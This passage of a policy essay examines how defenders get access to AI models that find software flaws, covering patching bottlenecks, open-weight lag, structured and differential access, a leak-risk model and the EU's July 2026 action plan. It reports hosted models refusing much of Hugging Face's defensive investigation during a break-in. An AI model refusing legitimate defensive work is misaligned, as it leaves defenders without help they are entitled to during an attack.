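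Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports better results with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, two of the models that had failed Semgrep's test. Vidoc used a standard review procedure that split the code into chunks. Vidoc reproduced the OpenBSD case and flaws in FreeBSD and the cryptography library Botan, though it calls its overall result "more mixed". The procedure probably explains the better result on OpenBSD, which supports Fort's point about systems.

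Pesoli and colleagues object that none of this is discovery. Someone who already knows which file contains a flaw has skipped most of the search. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times in the campaign that found the OpenBSD flaw, for under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The campaign produced "several dozen" findings. If that means between 24 and 48, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800, not including the cost of checking whether it was real.

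A fair comparison would give each system the same unexplored code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws. Fort says AISLE has effectively passed such a test. He wrote in a reply to the LessWrong version of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE's full system matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos at finding unknown flaws in heavily checked projects such as curl and OpenSSL. These results would be far better evidence than the experiment with small models, but Fort compiled them himself, and the two systems didn't start from equal conditions.

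Mozilla's results are the best sign that Mythos gave defenders an extra advantage. But Mozilla ran the model inside a system that generated tests, removed duplicates and tracked each bug through to release, so the model may not account for the whole tenfold increase. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

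Mythos may have had a larger lead in writing exploits. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* says both AISLE and Vidoc leave this open. If it did, restricting the model was easier to justify, because attackers need a working exploit while defenders can often fix a flaw without one.

### How long a head start lasts

Access to a better model helps defenders only until attackers have a similar one that nobody can monitor or switch off. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tried to measure how long that advantage lasts. It gave open-weight and closed models 70 short security tasks, along with simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

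AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, released in February, so it hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

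Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a newer estimate on 16 October, putting the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap has grown. That lag would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best closed models of early spring, but the estimate is too coarse to show whether the model has caught up with Mythos Preview.

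Uren thinks open-weight progress has made the argument over restricting Mythos pointless, and that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has such a model on their desk. He is probably right that these models will become that widespread, but six months is enough time to patch a lot of software if someone writes the patches and users install them.

### Is repair the real limit?

Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheap discovery moves the bottleneck to the people who have to deal with the findings. They split the cost of a campaign into five parts:

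total cost = finding possible flaws + confirming them + showing that they matter + preparing fixes + reviewing and shipping fixes

AI has made the first part much cheaper. The others still depend heavily on people, and their cost rises with every new report. In an earlier project, Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs between half an hour and two hours to check each report, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. The pay and times are assumptions, not Mozilla's figures, but they suggest that checking can easily cost as much as searching.

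Anthropic's open-source figures fit this argument. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. Several said they lacked capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

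The number is low partly because Anthropic normally gives developers 90 days before it discloses a flaw, and most of that time had yet to pass. Anthropic also missed some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But its figure of two weeks for an average patch may be too optimistic, because it presumably leaves out flaws that were not yet patched, which are likely to take longer.

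Repair is much less of a problem for organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws found in its code. In Claude Security's first three weeks, companies using it patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model any business could buy. The bottleneck is worst in volunteer projects, where a single report can take up someone's weekend.

Most of the companies' support doesn't address this directly. Most of Anthropic's original commitment was in credits, as is the $35 million fund for open-source security it added in August. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but not for a volunteer's time to review them. Pesoli and colleagues want whoever finds a flaw to confirm it and write a candidate fix before contacting the maintainer. They would judge such projects by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' work. Anthropic already confirms most flaws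 before reporting them, so it probably falls further short on candidate fixes.

Fixing a flaw can also create risk, because open-source projects often publish the code change before the update reaches users, and the change shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can therefore use a free model to exploit a flaw that someone else found, if they act before the update arrives. Getting updates to users faster would close this gap without requiring access to Mythos.

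### Companies choosing whom to protect

Places were limited, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide which defenders got access first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Five of the 11 Glasswing launch partners, including Cisco, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase, also appeared on OpenAI's list of early participants in April. Large firms run much of the software that everyone depends on, but they could also best afford to find their own flaws.

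*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, objects to one company making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first. It argues that Anthropic will miss things, and that the people who suffer when a hospital's software fails will have had no say in those decisions. Anthropic partly agrees and has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

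Secrecy also makes the programme hard to evaluate. Pesoli and colleagues note that when only a few organisations can run a model, nobody else can measure its false alarms or tell whether it reduced the total work or shifted work to maintainers. They prefer OpenAI's broader scheme for that reason, though they add that wider access doesn't guarantee better reporting.

Defenders outside the United States also have to worry about the US government, which showed with the June ban that it can cut them off overnight, whatever Anthropic thinks of them. Because the government has a role in reviewing Specialized Access, a European grid operator may need its approval as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic says, however, that such an operator should need only Defense Access for most defensive work.

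### Refused during a break-in

The July attack on Hugging Face is the clearest confirmed case of a defender being refused help. In its first account, the company didn't name the models that had blocked its requests. Fortune (2026), citing a later company account, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an attack "you can’t have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The refusals did happen, though Delangue has an interest in the question because his company is built around open models.

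They don't show that Hugging Face needed Mythos, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

After the attack, which OpenAI's own models had carried out, OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of investigation, but even its two-day target is slow for a company whose intruder moved through several internal systems in a weekend. Defenders therefore have to apply before they are attacked. Hugging Face also recommends that defenders keep a tested model ready on their own machines, which also means no provider or government can switch it off.

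## Rules for giving defenders access

Hugging Face's advice to keep a tested model on your own machines works only if someone has published a good enough model. People who want to help defenders disagree about whether developers should publish strong models, host them for controlled use, or give them to defenders first.

### Open release and marginal risk

One argument for open release is that nobody can list all the defenders in advance. A volunteer who maintains a small software library may not think of herself as a defender until someone attacks it. If she can download a model's weights, she doesn't have to apply for access or send sensitive data to the model's developer, and nobody can withdraw the model. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few leading providers because of the cost, the risk of losing access, and the fact that outsiders can't inspect the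 models.

Attackers get the same download, so the question is how much it adds to what they could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk. It is the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds little, however alarming its answers look. They propose six steps for assessing it:

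1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

By this standard, six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed were incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats themselves, and the results didn't always favour openness. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and the available defences were weak.

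The low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but they would fail if someone published a model as capable as Mythos before defenders had made much use of Mythos itself. The comparison can also mislead if each open model is judged only against the last one, because small changes add up, as they did with GPT-2.

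Supporters can fairly reply that the sixth step identifies the specific assumptions to recheck, which is more useful than arguing about openness in general. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle a release decision. It doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risk, and it doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When publication helps defence more

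Shevlane and Dafoe ask a related question about research in general. Their answer depends on several conditions:

| Question | Publication favours defence if |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | They probably would |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | They probably wouldn't |
| Who can use it? | Defenders can turn it into protection more easily than attackers can turn it into an attack |
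| Will it bring more people to work on a fix? | Many capable people will join in |
| Is there an effective fix? | There is, and it doesn't mean giving up something useful |
| How hard is it to spread the fix? | One organisation can install it for everyone |

For software flaws, the answers to the last two questions favor giving defenders access. For a centrifuge design, the answer to the third weighs against it, because the design helps a country make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Misuse of voice cloning is hard to fix. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. A software patch can't remove that habit, and running a detector on every call would mean monitoring private conversations and flagging some innocent ones.

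Much AI misuse exploits social habits like this one. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

One objection is that the first question has no single answer, since a government might build its own model while a lone criminal couldn't. A possible reply is that a developer should consider the whole population of attackers rather than just the most capable. That seems right, although the developer would have to guess how many attackers of each kind there are.

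Hacking models are a mixed case. Defenders have a lot to gain from access, because each flaw that such a model finds may have a quick fix. But publishing the model is riskier than publishing one flaw, because attackers could use it to search everyone's software at once, while a maintainer has to accept each fix. These conditions support a period of private access for defenders, followed by wider release, better than they support permanent secrecy.

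### Structured access

In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane described an option between publishing a model and withholding it, in which the developer lets people use the model without handing it over. Doing this safely requires use controls, which limit what people can do with the model, and modification controls, which stop them from removing those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Hosting the model makes both kinds of control much easier and lets the developer change the limits later.

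Selective access makes the developer very powerful. Axios noted that it also lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous for general release. This gives the companies some reason to favour customers who pay well.

Shevlane replies that the organisation running the model doesn't have to decide who may use it, since an outside body or a government could. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but governments have interests too, as the American ban on foreign users of Mythos showed. A body with published rules and some independence from both the organisation and governments would be safer, though someone would have to pay for it.

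A developer can also control use only as well as it can recognise misuse, which is hard when attackers and defenders ask a hacking model for the same things. This is the main reason to check who users are as well as what they ask.

### Differential access

Structured access is mainly a way to prevent misuse. Differential access, which policy researchers worked out in detail for cybersecurity in 2025, has the further aim of getting useful models to defenders who might not otherwise adopt them. There are three approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is:

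- **Promote access** suits models that add little risk. The developer makes the model widely available and may also subsidise or assist defenders who are slow to adopt it.
- **Manage access** suits models with moderate risk. Vetted users can do more than the public, and the developer monitors them more closely.
- **Deny by default** suits a model that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a well-resourced state. Only a few defenders get to use it, or they receive its results without using it.

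Even under the last approach, some defenders should benefit. Otherwise defenders can face an "offensive overhang", in which they have no experience of a new kind of attack and haven't fixed the flaws it would exploit. If a hostile state then builds or steals a similar model, it can attack all the defenders at once. Withholding a model from everyone therefore makes sense only if the developer expects to use the delay for something.

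Four example schemes show how this might work:

| Scheme | What defenders get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Support for infrastructure suppliers | Many security vendors and start-ups get early access and help with testing products for power or water companies | Operators adopt new tools slowly |
| Permission for security researchers | Vetted researchers can request exploits that filters block for everyone else | The developer has to verify many people and watch for stolen accounts |
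| Rapid-response group | A few major suppliers, such as Apple or CrowdStrike, look for flaws in their products before release | Members may not want to share secrets with competitors |
| Attack testing as a service | The developer or a government attacks a defender's systems with permission and reports the weaknesses | The defender has to open sensitive systems to the tester |

The testing service is the most interesting option for a very dangerous model, because defenders never get access to the model itself. Realistically imitating a state's hackers can take specialists weeks or months, and there are few such specialists. A model could make these tests available to far more organisations. But the tester may have to keep its methods secret, so defenders would get only an edited version of the lessons.

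A government tester would also have a reason to keep some flaws secret for its own use. The US National Security Agency used an exploit called EternalBlue for about five years before the underlying flaw became public in 2017. Any contract for such a service should require the tester to report every flaw it finds to someone who can fix it.

Critics of differential access can fairly say that it favours organisations that are already strong. A developer that ranks defenders by their importance and their ability to use a model safely will put Apple ahead of a rural water company. Supporters answer that safer Apple products protect everyone who uses them, and that the water company can get help through its security supplier. Such indirect protection works well for flaws in shared software but helps less if the water company's own network is badly set up. In that case, though, basic measures such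 as a second login step may do more than an advanced model would.

### How many teams to admit

An invented example shows what the number of defenders should depend on. Each vetted team fixes 5 flaws a month and has a 0.5% chance each month of leaking the model. An open model of equal ability arrives after six months, and from then on a leak makes no difference. For n teams over t months:

fixes = 5 × n × t

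chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿᵗ

Five teams fix 150 flaws with a 14% chance of a leak, while twenty teams fix 600 with a 45% chance. Admitting the extra fifteen teams adds 450 fixes and 31 percentage points of leak risk, so it is worthwhile if a leak would do less harm than about 1,440 fixes would prevent.

If the teams are all alike, the developer should admit either none of them or every team it can vet. Each additional team adds as many fixes as the one before but slightly less risk, because the model may already have leaked.

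A small group makes sense only if some teams are more useful or more secure than others. Suppose the first five teams still fix 5 flaws a month each, but the next fifteen fix only 2 each because they keep finding the same flaws. Suppose also that a leak does harm for each month attackers have the model before the open one arrives, so earlier leaks are worse. Over six months, attackers would have the leaked model for an average of 0.43 months with five teams and 1.49 months with twenty, counting cases with no leak as zero.

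The table shows the best number of teams. It measures harm in fixes, so a monthly harm of 200 means the leaked model does as much damage in a month as 200 fixes would prevent.

| Months until an open equivalent | Admit all 20 if monthly harm is below | Admit 5 if it is between | Admit nobody if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 430 | 430 and 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 170 | 170 and 350 | 350 |
| 12 | 110 | 110 and 180 | 180 |

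If the monthly harm is 200, the developer should admit twenty teams when an open equivalent is two months away, five when it is six months away, and none when it is a year away. A developer whose rivals are close behind can admit more teams because a leak would give attackers only a short lead.

Hosting the model changes the answer even more. The table assumes that a team leaks a copy that nobody can recall. If someone instead steals a team's password to a hosted model, and the developer closes the account within a month, attackers have access for about 0.15 months on average with five teams and 0.6 months with twenty. In the six-month case, the limit for admitting all twenty teams rises from 170 to 400, and the limit for admitting any rises from 350 to 1,000. Detecting stolen accounts quickly may therefore help defenders more than selecting the teams very carefully.

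The real numbers are much harder to get. Reporting a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, so a developer should count installed fixes rather than reported flaws. The harm from a leak is also uncertain because attackers have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches and by abusing login credentials in 22%. A better tool for finding flaws may not help criminals much if they can already buy stolen passwords cheaply.

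### Who qualifies and who decides

To get access, any defender should at least have a clean record, secure accounts and someone who can respond if things go wrong. A developer could also consider how many people depend on the applicant's work. Strict security requirements would shut out many schools, hospitals and water companies, which attackers often target because their security is weak. These organisations can still benefit if a qualified security firm uses the model for them. A researcher without an employer could qualify through a record of reporting flaws responsibly.

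The developer knows the model best but has a commercial interest in the decision. A regulator doesn't have that conflict, but it may be slow or put national interests first. A public body could set the criteria, developers could apply them, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals. Applicants would need written reasons for a refusal, which the biosecurity schemes described earlier propose or provide.

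An appeal also needs a deadline, but even a short one may be too long during an attack. A developer could give a known organisation closely monitored access for a few days while finishing the checks. An attacker could fake an emergency to get this access, so this approach would work best for organisations that had already registered.

Giving some companies access and refusing their competitors could raise problems under competition law. Governments could protect joint work on urgent flaws from antitrust claims, but if the protection is too broad, large security firms could use it to keep smaller ones out.

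### Monitoring and liability

Developers want to see how people use a dangerous model. Login times and the volume of requests can reveal a stolen account without showing much about the defender's work. The requests themselves reveal more, but they may contain customers' data, details of unpatched flaws or a map of the defender's network. Anyone who broke into the developer's logs would find the weaknesses of hundreds of organisations in one place.

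A reasonable compromise is for the developer to monitor usage patterns by default, read the content only when something looks wrong, and record who read it. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, could let software check requests without exposing them to the developer's staff, but this is harder to build than an ordinary log. Competition may also weaken monitoring, since defenders will often prefer the provider that asks to see the least.

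Unclear liability can make developers too cautious. A developer that lets a researcher write exploits may worry about being sued if one leaks. Governments could offer legal protection to developers that verify users and monitor them properly, and to researchers who follow the rules. This protection should not cover carelessness. Contracts that make the user liable for everything, as OpenAI's GPT-2 agreements did, are a poor alternative because small teams can't take on that risk.

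### When restrictions should end

A restriction that made sense at launch can later become unnecessary, so the developer should name the conditions for ending a restriction when it introduces one. For example, a restriction on a hacking model could end when an equivalent open model is released, or when most of the serious flaws that the model found in widely used software have been fixed.

Someone independent should judge whether each condition has been met, because a developer that profits from exclusive access has a reason to say it hasn't. Open models can catch up on finding flaws before writing exploits, so it may be better to lift restrictions one ability at a time. Reviews on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, would at least force the developer to explain any extension. The European rules on watermark detectors already take a similar approach by letting companies restrict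 text detectors only until more reliable methods become standard.

### Defenders abroad

Vetting often considers where an applicant is based and who owns it. This can keep a model away from a hostile government's contractors, but it can also exclude a hospital in a country with poor relations with Washington. Attackers can break into that hospital through the same software flaws as any other. Such defenders benefit most from fixes that reach every user and from security services that don't require direct access to the model. National cyber response teams could also apply on behalf of organisations that can't afford their own specialists.

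Even allies can't be sure of getting access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* describes months of concern among European governments about access to the most advanced models. Temporary US export controls made that concern more urgent.

### The European Commission's plan

In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, the European Commission accepts that safety may justify restricting defenders' access, but complains that providers often don't make clear how they choose who gets in. The Commission plans to write a "European Blueprint for structured access" with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by the end of 2026.

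The Blueprint is meant to set criteria for different kinds of applicant, including public authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers. It should also include security conditions, a simpler route for eligible organisations, and a way for providers to give early notice of new access programmes. It would also cover what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government cuts off access. Separately, the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states, which could help smaller countries that have little bargaining power on their own.

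These are sensible aims, and the contingency planning is especially useful after the events of June. But the Blueprint will be guidance and won't require providers to give anyone access, and the plan doesn't mention appeals. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and says Brussels is relying on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. The Commission's summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the Blueprint as future work when last updated on 24 November.

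The Commission has stronger powers over safety. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models. It can request access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. So the EU can press a company to give an inspector access to its model, but it has no similar power to get access for a hospital that wants to find flaws in its own systems.

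Two other projects in the plan may help defenders sooner. A secure testing platform, also due by the end of 2026, would let organisations try out models on simulated infrastructure. Participants would have to bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform would mainly help those that already have access to a model. A separate pilot matches important open-source software with sponsors, who could lend maintainers skilled people as well as AI tools. The pilot is more promising for volunteer projects, which often have more reports than they can handle.

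OpenAI began its own European programme two months before the Commission published its plan. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the company says it has worked with EU and national cyber agencies and infrastructure operators since early May to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. It describes this as in line with the Commission's approach, but doesn't say how many organisations have received access or how it chose them, which the Commission wants providers to make clearer.

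In the longer term, the Commission wants Europe to build its own leading models, so that nobody else can switch them off. It expects this to cost hundreds of billions of euros, much of it from private investors. For now, it advises organisations to start using the models they can already get, including open-source ones, to look for flaws.
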